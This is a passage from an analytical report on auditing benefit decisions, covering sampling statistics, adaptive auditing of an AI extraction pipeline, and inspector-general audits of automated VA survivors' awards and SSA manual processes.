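Random sampling lets the agency measure its error rate, but correcting the three errors its reviewers find still leaves about 1,997 wrong decisions. Finding the rest through random checks would take about 500 checks per error.

An error found in a sample is more useful if it leads the agency to a cause that many cases share. Some State Pension underpayments come from missing Home Responsibilities Protection, which protected the pensions of people caring for others at home. According to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), this accounts for £6 in every £10 underpaid because of faulty National Insurance records. DWP and HMRC set up a separate exercise to identify people who may have lost out, invite them to apply and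 pay what they are owed.

### When reviewers miss errors

The calculations so far assume that reviewers spot every error. If they catch only 70%, a true error rate of 0.2% looks like 0.14%, and the sample must grow to about 2,140 to keep the 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| True error rate | Wrong decisions per million | Checks needed if reviewers catch every error | Checks needed if they catch 70% |
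|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 427 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,497 | 2,139 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 5,990 | 8,558 |

If these reviewers found no errors in a sample of 1,500, the true error rate could now be as high as about 0.29%. A larger sample makes up for the lower chance of seeing an error, but it does not correct the estimate. Even after 100,000 checks, these reviewers would report a rate of about 0.14%.

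The 70% is also an average. Reviewers might catch nearly every misread payslip but never notice an outdated work allowance, and then no sample, however large, would reveal that error.

Reviewers can also call a correct award wrong. If they did so once in every 1,000 correct cases, a sample of 1,500 would produce about 1.5 correct awards wrongly counted as errors, alongside 2.1 real errors. When errors are rare, even careful reviewers could badly inflate the estimated error rate.

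To avoid counting correct awards as errors, DWP sends every error its reviewers find to an officer from the benefit concerned, who checks it against the law. Cases marked correct receive less attention. Experienced staff check all the work of new reviewers, while expert checkers and the National Audit Office recheck a selection of cases. The estimates are therefore better protected against false errors than against missed ones, and DWP accepts that complex official errors can be hard to identify. The US food assistance programme rechecks cases more widely. States review about 50,000 cases a year and the federal government reviews about half of them again, according to FOX 5 New York's report *USDA*.

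### Faults in small groups

An overall error rate can look tolerable even when one group has a very high one. Suppose 1% of the million decisions involve an unusual payslip layout, and the software gets half of those 10,000 decisions wrong, making 5,000 errors. A random sample of 1,500 decisions would include about 15 from this group, of which seven or eight would be wrong.

Reviewers would almost certainly see some of these errors. But the errors would be scattered through 1,500 files, with an overall error rate of 0.5%, so reviewers might treat them as ordinary mistakes. They would notice the pattern only if they recorded the payslip layout in each file and compared error rates between layouts.

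Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the cases into groups and drawing a sample from each. If reviewers took 100 of their 1,500 cases from the unusual payslips, they would expect to find about 50 errors and would almost certainly notice the problem. Even ten cases would probably be enough, since the chance of finding no errors among them is about one in 1,000.

Results from a stratified sample need weighting before they can be projected to the whole caseload. Each of the 100 unusual payslips in the sample represents 100 decisions, and each of the other 1,400 cases represents about 707. If the checks found 50 errors, all among the unusual payslips, the weighted estimate of the overall error rate would be 0.5%. Dividing 50 errors by 1,500 checks without weighting would give 3.3%.

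DWP stratifies its Housing Benefit sample by age group and by whether claimants also receive certain other benefits, but it draws a simple random sample for Universal Credit. A group making up 1% of Universal Credit claims would therefore contribute about 40 cases a year. If half of those cases were wrong, the group's estimated error rate would have a margin of about 15 percentage points either way. That would be precise enough to reveal a serious fault if someone analysed the group separately.

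### Choosing cases as the audit proceeds

Stratifying by payslip layout works only if someone already suspects that layout affects errors. In adaptive auditing, the auditor looks for the group with more errors during the audit, using each result to decide which cases to check next and when to stop. Standard statistical tests are not valid for this, because an auditor who keeps testing until something turns up will eventually raise a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit false alarms.

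One method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the software must be at least 83% accurate in every sizeable group, and the auditor starts with £1. Before each check, the auditor chooses a group where the software seems less accurate and bets that its accuracy there is, say, 63%. If the software got the case wrong, the auditor's money is multiplied by 0.37 ÷ 0.17, or about 2.18. If the software got it right, the money is multiplied by 0.63 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.76.

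When the group's true accuracy is 83%, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and when it is higher, the auditor tends to lose money. So if the software meets the standard, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20, however the auditor picks groups and whenever they stop. An auditor who reaches £20 has evidence, at the usual 5% level, that some group falls below the standard. Four errors in a row would be enough to reach £20, and in a group with 58% accuracy, it would typically take about 18 checks.

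More flexible versions adjust the 63% as results come in. They can also spread the bets over different starting points, so that poor choices early in the audit matter less.

An audit that finds nothing needs a separate test. Zhou and colleagues test whether the results contradict the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a weak group within a set number of checks. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has used up those checks. A pass shows only that this strategy found no weak group within that limit. In simulations using science questions, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed software with a real defect. A pass is evidence that the software is sound in every sizeable group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak group that existed.

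The team also tested the method on a language-model pipeline that extracts social facts from clinical notes, such as housing stability, substance use and whether a patient has support. People had already read 81 notes and recorded answers in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the human answers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time depending on the category. With 81 notes, the 58% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so that category was clearly worse than average.

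The automated auditor had no access to the categories. It converted each query sent to the pipeline into numbers representing its meaning, predicted where the pipeline would do badly, and updated the prediction after every check. Over time, it concentrated its checks on the weak categories. The most flexible version of the test detected the problem more often and with fewer checks than any other method except one that was given the poor categories in advance.

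The result may not carry over to benefits. The experiment measured agreement with human readers, but a wrong fact about someone's housing or health does not always lead to a wrong payment. The human answers were also ready before the audit began, whereas DWP's reviewers have to interview a claimant and wait for documents, so choosing each case after seeing the previous result would be slow. Checking an extracted wage against the image of the payslip would be much quicker, and is a more promising use of the method.

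Benefit faults may also be rarer and harder to recognise. The experiments looked for groups with much lower accuracy that made up at least 5% of cases, five times the size of the group with unusual payslips. An auditor using the same betting formula would typically need about 3,900 checks to show that a group with an error rate of 0.4% exceeded a standard of 0.2%. That assumes the auditor already knew which group to check and bet on exactly the right rate. An auditor that searches by the meaning of text might also miss a fault that depends on dates, such as two paydays falling in one assessment period.

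DWP would still need its random sample. An adaptive auditor seeks out difficult cases, so its results cannot give the average error rate that DWP reports in its accounts.

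## An audit of fully automated awards: survivors' benefits at the VA

The random samples that DWP and SSA take cover whole benefits, so they reveal little about any one automated system. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used random sampling to check a single system, which grants benefits to veterans' survivors with no official involved. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), published on 30 April, suggests that about one award in 20 led to a wrong payment. Nearly every decision or letter also broke a rule about listing the evidence or explaining the award.

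### How the system makes an award

Dependency and Indemnity Compensation is a monthly tax-free payment to the surviving spouse, children or parents of certain veterans and service members. Survivors can qualify if the veteran died of a "service-connected" condition, meaning an illness or injury that VA accepts resulted from military service. They can also qualify if VA rated the veteran 100% disabled by such a condition at death, or if VA medical treatment caused the death. The audit covered only awards based on a service-connected cause of death.

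VA staff told the auditors that they began phasing in automation for these claims in May 2020. VA's written reply to the audit gives November 2019, which fits better with a defect report a VA analyst filed in April 2020. VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service wrote the rules, and VA's technology office turned them into code.

The software scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, extracts data from them and applies the rules. If the claim passes, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and produces the letter to the survivor. A claim that fails a rule at any stage goes to staff at an office in Philadelphia. There, one employee gathers the evidence and another decides, and the person who enters an award cannot also authorise it. An automated award skips these handovers, so a person might examine it only if a quality reviewer selects it or the survivor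 queries it.

The system is attractive because survivors have often waited a long time. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports VA testimony that pending survivors' claims fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026. VA partly credited automated tools but did not separate their effect from that of other changes.

### From nine errors to "at least $2.7 million"

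The auditors sampled from 8,488 claims that the system granted between September 2023 and August 2024. High blood pressure (hypertension) had caused or contributed to the death in 1,003 of them, and the other 7,485 involved other causes. The auditors checked 80 claims from each group against the law and VA's procedures manual. Some of these claims fell outside the scope of the review, so the auditors estimated that about 8,119 of the 8,488 were within it.

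Nine of the 160 cases had an error that affected payment. In such cases, the software had accepted a condition unrelated to military service, failed to verify the claimant's eligibility, set the wrong start date, or left out an extra allowance for a surviving spouse who needs a carer.

The auditors estimated that 418 of the 8,119 awards, or 5.1%, were wrong. They found nine errors in a sample of 160 cases, but had to weight the results because hypertension cases made up half of the sample and only about an eighth of the awards. Each hypertension case represented about 12.5 awards, and each of the others about 89. Without weighting, the estimate would have been 457.

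The auditors did not publish how the nine errors split between the two groups, but only one split fits their total. Five hypertension errors weighted at 12.5 each and four other errors weighted at 89 each come to about 418. The error rates would then be 6.3% for hypertension and 5% for other causes. The groups would differ by only one error, which could easily be chance.

The split of five and four supports the auditors in a dispute with VA. VA had "significant concerns" about how they had found hypertension claims "more prone to error", and complained that they had not explained how the two groups compared. VA OIG answered that it had made no such finding. Early tests had suggested a higher risk, so it had reviewed extra hypertension cases to check. It had also shown the method to VA's head of quality sampling at the start, and VA raised no objection until its formal comments. Still, VA's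 request for separate results was reasonable, and publishing them would have settled the dispute.

With only nine errors, the estimate is rough. One more among the other causes of death would have raised it by about 89.

| | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval | Minimum used in the audit's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with a wrong payment | 418 | 124 to 713 | 189 |
| Improper payments | $6.7 million | $1.6 million to $11.8 million | $2.7 million |

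The interval for awards runs from 1.5% to 8.8% of the total, but in their main findings the auditors claim only that "at least 2 percent" of decisions led to improper payments. That figure comes from the minimum of 189. A two-sided 90% interval allows a 5% risk of error at each end. Auditors who state only a minimum can accept the whole 10% risk at the lower end, which raises the lower limit from 124 to 189 awards, and from $1.6 million to $2.7 million.

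The auditors chose the minimum because an estimate based on so few errors is highly variable. The minimum is good evidence that the problem is real but a poor guide to its size. The minimums of 2% for the error rate and $2.7 million for the amount paid wrongly are less than half the best estimates.

The auditors' $2.7 million total combines overpayments and underpayments, and they do not give the amount of each. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, instead describes the total as overpayments for deaths wrongly labelled as service-related. Based on the best estimates, the average wrong award involved about $16,000.

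### Claims the sample left out

The auditors sampled only claims that the software had granted. The software does not refuse claims, but passes any it cannot grant to staff. If it fails to recognise a good claim, the survivor first faces a delay. The audit does not show how many good claims the software passed to staff, how long those survivors waited, or how many of them staff then wrongly refused.

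Nieberg reports that the inspector general warned the errors might mean the system was also rejecting legitimate claims, although the auditors had found no examples. But the auditors describe a process in which only staff can refuse a claim.

The auditors also took no matching sample of claims decided by staff, so their results cannot show whether the software makes more or fewer mistakes than people do. Some of the defects probably also occurred in staff decisions, since VA staff told the auditors that claims processors often used a shorter explanation than the manual required at the time.

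### What "98%" counts

The audit does not support the headline of Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). The auditors found that the available evidence justified most of the awards. The 98% appears to be the share of decisions or letters with at least one legal or procedural defect.

| Defect | Sampled cases, out of 160 | Estimated total, out of 8,119 |
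|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter did not state favourable findings | 145 | 7,166 |
| Letter did not describe the evidence properly | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal code sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

Every decision in the sample failed the evidence requirement. The statistical lower limit for that defect is 7,969 decisions, or 98% of the total, which the auditors round to "at least 8,000". This figure may understate the number of defective documents, but it is about 19 times the best estimate of how many survivors received the wrong amount of money.

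Some of the defects violated federal law. VA must give claimants a summary of the evidence it considered, but most of the automated decisions listed only the death certificate. They often left out, for example, the evidence VA had used to confirm that the claimant was the surviving spouse.

Even when VA grants a claim, it must also tell the claimant which findings were in their favour, such as that the death was service-connected or that the claimant was an eligible dependant. A favourable finding binds later VA decision-makers unless they identify a clear and unmistakable error, so it could protect a widow if VA reopened her case. The automated letters had a section headed "Findings of Facts", but it usually referred the reader to a general attachment about the legal criteria.

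Other defects violated only VA's manual. The letters described evidence with phrases such as "Proof of the Veteran's death", without the form numbers or dates of receipt that the manual requires. A missing date can matter, because it makes the start date of the benefit harder to check. The order of entries on an internal code sheet matters much less, and a survivor would be unlikely to notice it.

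VA removed the requirement for a long explanation from the manual in March 2025, the month the auditors presented their first findings. The auditors accept that a short explanation is often enough, but point out that the software cannot identify cases that need a fuller one.

VA disputes the legal part of the audit. In a reply signed by the senior benefits official J. Margarita Devlin, it says the automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". VA argues that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. Neither argument justifies giving a survivor no such finding in either document. VA's own staff had also agreed with the auditors about the evidence lists in March 2025 and about the favourable findings in May, which is hard to reconcile with its position. VA nevertheless plans to add the findings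 to its letters.

### A reading error or a rule error?

The best-known wrong award in the audit involved two conditions with similar names. CCK Law's *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits* reports that the veteran died in 2023 of acute respiratory failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with congestive heart failure and pulmonary hypertension as contributing causes. None of these conditions was service-connected.

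However, VA had accepted the veteran's ordinary hypertension as service-connected, a commentator told Public Radio East. Ordinary hypertension is high pressure in the arteries throughout the body, while pulmonary hypertension affects the arteries of the lungs. VA would have needed a medical opinion to link the two conditions. According to Nieberg, the system approved the claim within two days and the payments totaled $22,692.

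The auditors do not publish what the software extracted from the death certificate, so the type of error is unclear. The software may have dropped the word "pulmonary" (an extraction error), extracted the full name but filed it under the wrong condition (a matching error), or applied a rule that accepts any cause of death containing the word "hypertension" (a rule error).

A rule error seems most likely, because VA OIG attributes the deficiencies in general to "flaws in automation rules and processes". VA could test this by running the software on other certificates that mention pulmonary hypertension. If the software read each one correctly and still granted the claim, the fault would be in the matching or the rules.

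An earlier VA OIG audit examined an automation project for veterans seeking a higher disability rating for hypertension. It found errors in 27% of those claims, according to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023). Larry Reinkemeyer, who led the audit, attributed the errors largely to the system's failure to recognise data. That software only summarised medical evidence to help claims processors decide. A careful processor could therefore have caught a misreading before it affected a payment, but nobody can do that for an automated survivors' award.

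### Why VA's own checks missed the defects

VA uses separate checklists to review the quality of automated and staff decisions. For staff decisions, reviewers check the summary of evidence, the research behind the claim and whether the overall decision was appropriate. For automated decisions, they check whether the software extracted data wrongly, departed from its rules or granted a claim because of a defect.

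The automation checklist did not cover favourable findings, the description of the evidence, the explanation or the code sheet, so a reviewer could have completed it correctly for all 160 sampled cases without recording a defect that was present in every one. VA also ran reviews after system upgrades and when it noticed trends, but neither kind of review led to a recommendation to improve the automation during the audited year.

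VA agreed to revise the checklist but said it "will never mirror" the one for staff decisions. It argued that the staff checklist exists to find "human variance" and that rule-based software has none. The auditors replied that the two checklists need not be identical, as long as reviewers can find decisions and letters that break the law or the manual.

VA is right that reviewers do not need to check letters written by software for an individual employee's mistakes. But because the letters are so alike, a defect in one is likely to be in thousands of others, so checking the wording is important and takes little work. A lawyer who compared a handful of these letters with the statute would probably have found the missing findings without a random sample.

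In April 2020 a VA analyst reported in the agency's defect-tracking system that automated decisions were listing only the death certificate as evidence. The Pension and Fiduciary Service closed the report that month without taking action. It reasoned that the letter would list the application and the decision would list the death certificate, which together would satisfy the law. The quality-review checklist did not cover the evidence lists, so later reviews gave managers no reason to reconsider.

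The auditors looked at 20 more automated decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. By then, more than five years had passed since the analyst's report and about six months since the auditors' first briefing.

The same automation system had also produced errors in burial claims. It began handling them in April 2020, according to an earlier review by VA OIG (2025). The trade news site MeriTalk reports that the auditors sampled 150 claims and estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 contained an error. VA OIG put the questioned costs at $1.9 million.

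Scott Hope of the charity Disabled American Veterans told Nieberg that he supports rule-based processing but expects some complacency from people who rely on it too much. He wants the resources for checking to grow with the number of automated decisions. More reviewers would find more wrong payments, but with the old checklist they would have kept missing the defects in the notices.

### The PACT Act and what Congress was told

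The PACT Act of 2022 expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. Section 701(b) required VA to give Congress a plan for modernising its benefits technology, including how it would incorporate a list of principles. One principle is that automation of claims "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation". Two others are that employees should continue to decide whether to approve claims and grant benefits, and that automation should not reduce claimants' due process rights or VA's duty to notify them.

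A system that grants survivors' claims from start to finish plainly departs from the first two principles, but VA argues that this is lawful. A week before the Act became law, its lawyers advised that the principles used "aspirational and permissive" language, with "should" instead of "must". In their view, VA had to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles, but section 701(b) did not stop it from paying certain survivors' benefits automatically.

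An earlier bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, gives this reading some support. It expressed views on automation as a "sense of Congress", which states an opinion without creating a duty. A summary by the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *VA Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, describes the aim as setting "guiding principles". In the final Act, the principles became part of a duty to report. Section 701(b) therefore probably does not forbid automated awards, but VA did have to explain to Congress how these awards fitted the principles.

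VA gave little explanation. Its *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023) repeats the principle against end-to-end automation and refers readers to passages about decision-support tools, which gather evidence or propose a decision for a claims processor to review. "Pension Automation" appears in a table of systems whose code VA planned to restructure.

The plan discloses that notice of a veteran's death can trigger an automatic burial payment. But the auditors found that neither the plan nor its December 2024 supplement disclosed that software was granting some service-connected death claims with no human involvement.

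VA's testimony to a House committee in June 2023 left a similar impression. Tellez (2023) said that a key principle of section 701(b) was "embracing automated decision support tools". The plan lists that first among VA's own modernisation principles, not among the nine it reproduces from the Act. A member of Congress who relied on the plan and this testimony could easily have believed that an employee still approved every such claim.

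The auditors recommended that VA ask its lawyers whether the plan complied with section 701(b) and correct it if necessary. VA agreed in principle but noted that it had already taken legal advice on the question. The auditors did not rule that VA had broken the law.

### Repairs since the audit

On 8 July 2026 VA OIG closed two of its three recommendations as implemented, those on revising the checklist and consulting the lawyers. The closure entry does not include the lawyers' conclusions. The most important recommendation, to bring the automated decisions and letters into line with the law and the manual, is still open, and so is the full $2,727,764 in questioned costs.

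Five days later, Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testified to Congress for its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). He repeated the inspector general's findings and added no new test of survivors' awards. His testimony is more useful on VA's general record, reporting that VA has fully implemented 28 of the 43 recommendations GAO has made about its disability compensation programme since 2021.

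Thomas also reported that VA expects generative AI to do more claims work, including "preliminary adjudication", and warned that even its designers may not fully understand how it produces its outputs. The inspector general's auditors could at least study the written rules for the survivors' awards.

VA's main remedy for the survivors' system is to replace it with a platform called Smart Pension Automation. VA planned to launch it in April 2026, then add the changes the auditors wanted and finish by 31 October. In May a VA spokesperson told Nieberg that the agency was on track to carry out the recommendations later in the year. VA does not appear to have confirmed publicly that the new platform is in use.

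The changes VA has listed would improve the explanations and code sheets, add the dates it received evidence, and update the favourable findings. None deals specifically with the faults behind the wrong payments, such as treating pulmonary hypertension as ordinary hypertension. The open recommendation is broad enough to cover those faults, but it concerns how the system works from now on.

The three recommendations do not include a search of VA's past awards for the other errors, which number about 400 at the best estimate from the sample. If a rule caused the hypertension mistake, VA could find similar cases by searching for awards where the death certificate mentions pulmonary hypertension and the veteran's service-connected condition was ordinary hypertension. Wrong monthly awards may continue until VA finds and corrects them.

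## Audits of SSA: alerts, manual corrections and records of death

Software at the VA granted survivors' awards without anyone checking the individual case, whereas software at SSA often flags a possible error for an employee to correct. SSA's Office of Inspector General (SSA OIG) has audited several of these manual tasks and found unfinished or faulty work in each. Each audit covers one process, so the error rates cannot be combined into a figure for SSA's overall accuracy. SSA's stewardship reviews, the source of its estimate of about $16 billion in improper payments, are a better guide to overall accuracy.

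### Earnings alerts in Supplemental Security Income

A new job can reduce or end a person's Supplemental Security Income (SSI). According to SSA OIG, wages were among the three leading causes of SSI overpayments in fiscal 2025. Recipients are supposed to report their earnings, but SSA also compares its SSI records with its other systems and with data from federal and state agencies, as El Cronista's *Social Security is reviewing SSI cases more closely* explains.

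If an SSI record shows no earnings but a wage record under the same Social Security number shows pay from a supermarket, the conflict creates an alert. An employee then has to find out whether the wages belong to the recipient, which months they cover and whether SSA has already counted them. If the payment is wrong, the employee corrects it and documents the reason.

In September 2026 SSA OIG reported on a sample of 100 recipients with earnings alerts. Staff had properly resolved the alerts for 20 of them and had cleared the alerts for another 17 without full documentation. For the other 63, staff had not started or not finished the review, and these cases had been pending for 733 days on average. If a job should have reduced someone's payment by $250 a month, a delay that long would produce an overpayment of about $6,000.

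From this sample, the auditors estimated that SSA had overpaid about 333,800 people by roughly $1 billion in total, or about $3,000 each. Staff had closed 17 of the 80 problem cases, and some of those payments may have been right, though Foster, who reports the estimate, describes all 80 as unresolved. With a sample of 100, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The $1 billion is probably less certain, because the amounts can vary widely between cases.

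In Universal Credit, a wrong wage figure from HMRC changes that month's award. An SSI alert does not change a payment until an employee acts on it, so a wrong match does not immediately alter the payment, but a correctly identified overpayment continues.

According to the Social Security Advisory Board, quoted in the newsletter Debt Dispatch, SSA staff must process "upwards of ten million SSI changes per year" by hand. Romina Boccia and Tyler Turman of the Cato Institute, also cited in the newsletter, partly blame SSI's errors on SSA's failure to use automated verification tools. Better data would help, but the earnings alerts already come from an automated match. More matching would only lengthen the queue unless SSA had more staff or let software settle the simpler cases.

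SSA had 48,530 full-time permanent employees at the end of September 2026, about 2,300 fewer than a year earlier, according to Foster's *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*. Since July 2025, about 1,000 field office employees have been available each day to answer calls to the national telephone line. The inspector general's auditors did not review field office workloads, so it is unclear whether the phone work took time away from alerts.

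An earlier audit of SSA's processing centres, which correct records and handle complex payments, suggests that delay roughly doubled the improper payments associated with their backlog. NewsNation's *Social Security backlog leads to $1 billion in improper payments* reports that these payments would have been about $534 million if staff had dealt with the pending work at the earliest opportunity. The backlog grew from 3.2 million actions in 2018 to 4.6 million in 2023, although the centres met their performance goals in four of the six years. Of 139 sampled actions, 102 had been pending for at least 300 days. According to FEDweek, the auditors attributed the backlog's growth mainly to unexpected staff losses, heavier workloads and less overtime funding than SSA had expected.

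People who are owed money also wait. Foster reports that 2.5 million SSI underpayments were pending in September 2024, and that staff had not taken the steps required to pay 1.1 million of them, worth about $291 million, or roughly $265 each. SSA has already recorded these underpayments, so better detection would not get the money to recipients sooner.

### Critical payments

An SSA employee can start a "critical payment" by hand when a regular benefit has not arrived, more money is due or a person cannot afford food, shelter or medical care. SSA OIG's *Accuracy of Critical Payments* (2026) reviewed 175 of these payments from fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023).

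SSA divides its master file of retirement, survivors' and disability beneficiaries into 20 equal segments by the last two digits of the Social Security number. The auditors took one segment, found 3,549 critical payments in it and drew their sample of 175 at random from those. They multiplied 3,549 by 20 to estimate a national total of 70,980. The method is sound because a person's last two digits should be unrelated to whether they need a critical payment. By chance alone, the count in one segment would typically differ from the average by about 2%.

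Staff made errors in 66 of the 175 payments (38%), which would be about 27,000 payments nationwide. The 38% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way at the 90% confidence level, which the auditors use elsewhere in the audit.

| Problem | Payments affected, out of 175 |
|---|---|
| Field office missed a deduction or special circumstance | 18 |
| Processing centre adjusted the person's records wrongly | 19 |
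| Staff recorded a replacement payment wrongly | 23 |
| Staff did not follow the procedure for suspected direct deposit fraud | 6 |

SSA OIG announced this finding in *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026), but not every error left a person with the wrong amount of money. Most of the 23 wrongly recorded replacement payments instead led to a wrong total on the annual statement that beneficiaries use for their tax returns. Errors in 20 of the 175 cases (11%) led to improper payments that the later review did not prevent or correct.

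The auditors estimate these improper payments at about $12 million nationally, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly $7 million to $16 million. They excluded one error of $49,884 as an outlier. Including it would have raised the estimate to about $32 million.

Two checks should catch mistakes in critical payments. A second employee approves each payment before SSA issues it, and processing centre staff review it afterwards. The approvers let through all 18 field office errors in the table. In one, an employee issued $2,972 without deducting $238 in Medicare premiums. The later review caught that error and 16 others that affected the amount paid, worth about $5,300 in total.

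However, the processing centre staff must also adjust the person's benefit and debt records, and mistakes in these adjustments led to about $74,000 in improper payments to 17 people. One employee entered a new overpayment as $0 instead of about $2,700, so SSA did not recover the money. Without the outlier, the total is about $24,000, which is still more than four times the value of the errors these staff caught. An extra manual check can therefore add errors if the checker also has to make complicated corrections.

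The auditors could not establish why staff made the mistakes, but they pointed to unclear guidance and weak software controls. Processing centre staff may have to consult more than six complex policies to correct the records. The payment system does not warn them when an amount conflicts with the person's payment history or when the person already has an overpayment. The auditors recommended warnings for both situations, and SSA agreed to add them.

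Critical payments are exceptions, often urgent ones, so staff probably make fewer errors on ordinary claims, and it would be unfair to compare these results with the 5% of automated VA awards that led to a wrong payment. The audit is still good evidence against treating manual processing as an error-free standard for judging software. Retroactive child benefits at SSA provide similar evidence. According to Foster, the inspector general blames manual processing errors for about $760 million in wrong payments to 195,260 beneficiaries.

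### Administrative sanctions

SSA can suspend benefits as a penalty when someone makes a false statement or fails to report important information. The first sanction lasts six months, the second 12 and any later one 24. An employee decides whether to impose a sanction, works out the dates and enters them by hand.

SSA OIG's *Administrative Sanctions and Benefit Withholding* (2026) sampled 225 of the 6,568 people referred to SSA for a possible sanction between June 2017 and May 2022, and found errors in 168 cases (75%). The auditors sampled two groups of very different sizes, so 75% is not the error rate for all 6,568 people.

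| | Sanction on benefit record | No sanction on benefit record |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 508 | 6,060 |
| People sampled | 100 | 125 |
| Processing errors in sample | 92 | 30 |
| Documentation errors in sample | 75 | 65 |
| Either kind of error in sample | 98 | 70 |

After weighting for the size of each group, about 59% of all the people referred had an error of some kind, and about 29% had a processing error.

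The auditors' estimate of $49.6 million in improper payments looks far too high. Nearly all of it, $49.3 million, comes from the larger group, where six sampled people had errors totalling $48,857, or about $8,143 each. The auditors estimate that 291 people in that group had such errors. At $8,143 each, the total would be about $2.4 million, whereas $49.3 million would mean almost $170,000 each. The auditors probably multiplied $8,143 by all 6,060 people in the group by mistake, which gives almost exactly the published figure. For the smaller group they used the usual method and got $316,603, so a corrected total would be about $2.7 million. *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*, by the advocacy group Empire Justice Center, repeats the $49.6 million figure.

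In 47 cases, employees suspended benefits for the wrong months, for the wrong length of time or before appeal rights had expired. As a result, SSA withheld too little from 17 people and too much from seven, who together lost $18,527. In another 22 cases, SSA should have imposed a sanction but kept paying, at a cost of $99,170.

The clearest system error was a repeated offer of an appeal. SSA first sends a letter explaining the sanction and the right to appeal. People should not be offered an appeal again when the suspension later begins, but 73 of the 77 who received a suspension notice were. For retirement, survivors' and disability insurance, SSA's software should have suppressed the second notice. For SSI, an employee should have suppressed it by hand. The auditors do not divide the 73 cases between these two causes, or give an overall split between staff and system errors.

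Some failures involve both a staff error and a missing alert. In January 2018 an employee approved a sanction for a man who was not receiving SSI at the time, so SSA deferred it. The employee did not add the required note to the man's record. When he became eligible in September 2023, no system alerted staff to the sanction, and SSA paid him $5,046 that it should have withheld. SSA already has software that alerts staff when a beneficiary is in prison, and a similar alert could have prevented the payment.

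Poor records can also hurt the person facing the sanction. Staff had not adequately documented 140 of the 225 cases. The auditors found that the first notice was missing, incomplete or wrong for 18 of the 135 people whom SSA had approved for a sanction. Empire Justice Center warns that a deferred sanction has no time limit and may take effect years later, when the person first becomes entitled to benefits. By then it could be very hard to establish whether the original decision was justified.

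### False records of death

A false record of death can stop a living person's benefits. It can also cause problems elsewhere, because SSA shares death records with other agencies and outside organisations. People wrongly listed as dead have had bank accounts closed, credit refused and tax refunds delayed.

SSA OIG's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) describes two main causes of these errors. An employee may type the wrong Social Security number when recording a genuine death report, which is a matching error, or the report itself may be false, whether it comes from a relative, a bank or another government agency.

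SSA recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of the records were wrong. These errors made up 0.22% of the records and affected an average of 34 people a day. The count includes only the mistakes SSA has found, so the true number may be higher.

The error rate also depends on how many deaths SSA records. In March 2025, SSA said there were usually more than 3 million death reports a year, with fewer than 10,000 errors, according to CBS News' *What Social Security says to do if you're incorrectly listed as dead*. The auditors do not explain why the total for 2025 was so much larger. If SSA was adding old deaths missing from its files, the error rate could fall even if no fewer living people were harmed.

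For the audit itself, the inspector general took a random sample of 175 from the 24,219 beneficiaries who had at least one false death record between 2020 and 2024. Staff had followed the rules in 95 cases. In 78 cases, or 45%, they had not documented why SSA recorded the death, why they removed the record, or both. They may still have had proof that the person was alive. But without the reason for the original mistake, SSA cannot tell how many false death records come from typing errors and how many from bad reports, so it does not know which problem to fix first.

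In the other two cases, about 1%, staff had corrected the death record but had not updated the payment record to restore any benefits due. If the same share applied to all 24,219 beneficiaries, about 280 people would have been affected. Because the sample included only two such cases, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 1,000. The auditors did not make this projection. The 1% also cannot be applied to the 12,504 errors from 2025, which come from a different year and are not limited to beneficiaries.

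Between November 2018 and October 2022, SSA's software rejected nearly 1.5 million of the 13.7 million death reports that states submitted, according to Social Security News. More than 1.4 million of these had failed its verification checks. Stricter checks protect living people from being recorded as dead, but if SSA rejects a correct report, it may go on paying someone who has died. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how well the checks work unless SSA also checks how many of the rejected reports were correct.

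SSA announced on 20 October that it had added 17 million missing dates of death, using its own systems and State Department information. AframNews' *Social Security Updates 42 Million Records, Reviews 8.5 Million More* gives no error rate for the new dates. If one in 10,000 were assigned to living people, 1,700 people would have to prove they were alive.

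## How DWP selects and reviews Universal Credit claims

DWP has put thousands of people to work rechecking Universal Credit claims that are already being paid, through a programme called Targeted Case Review, whereas at SSA many alerts wait years for an employee to deal with them. DWP also uses a statistical model to pick out suspicious requests for advances and is testing another to choose claims for review. Targeted reviews like these can find many more errors than a random sample of a few thousand claims, but they cannot give an overall error rate, and they make demands on people whose payments are correct.

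### From selection to outcome

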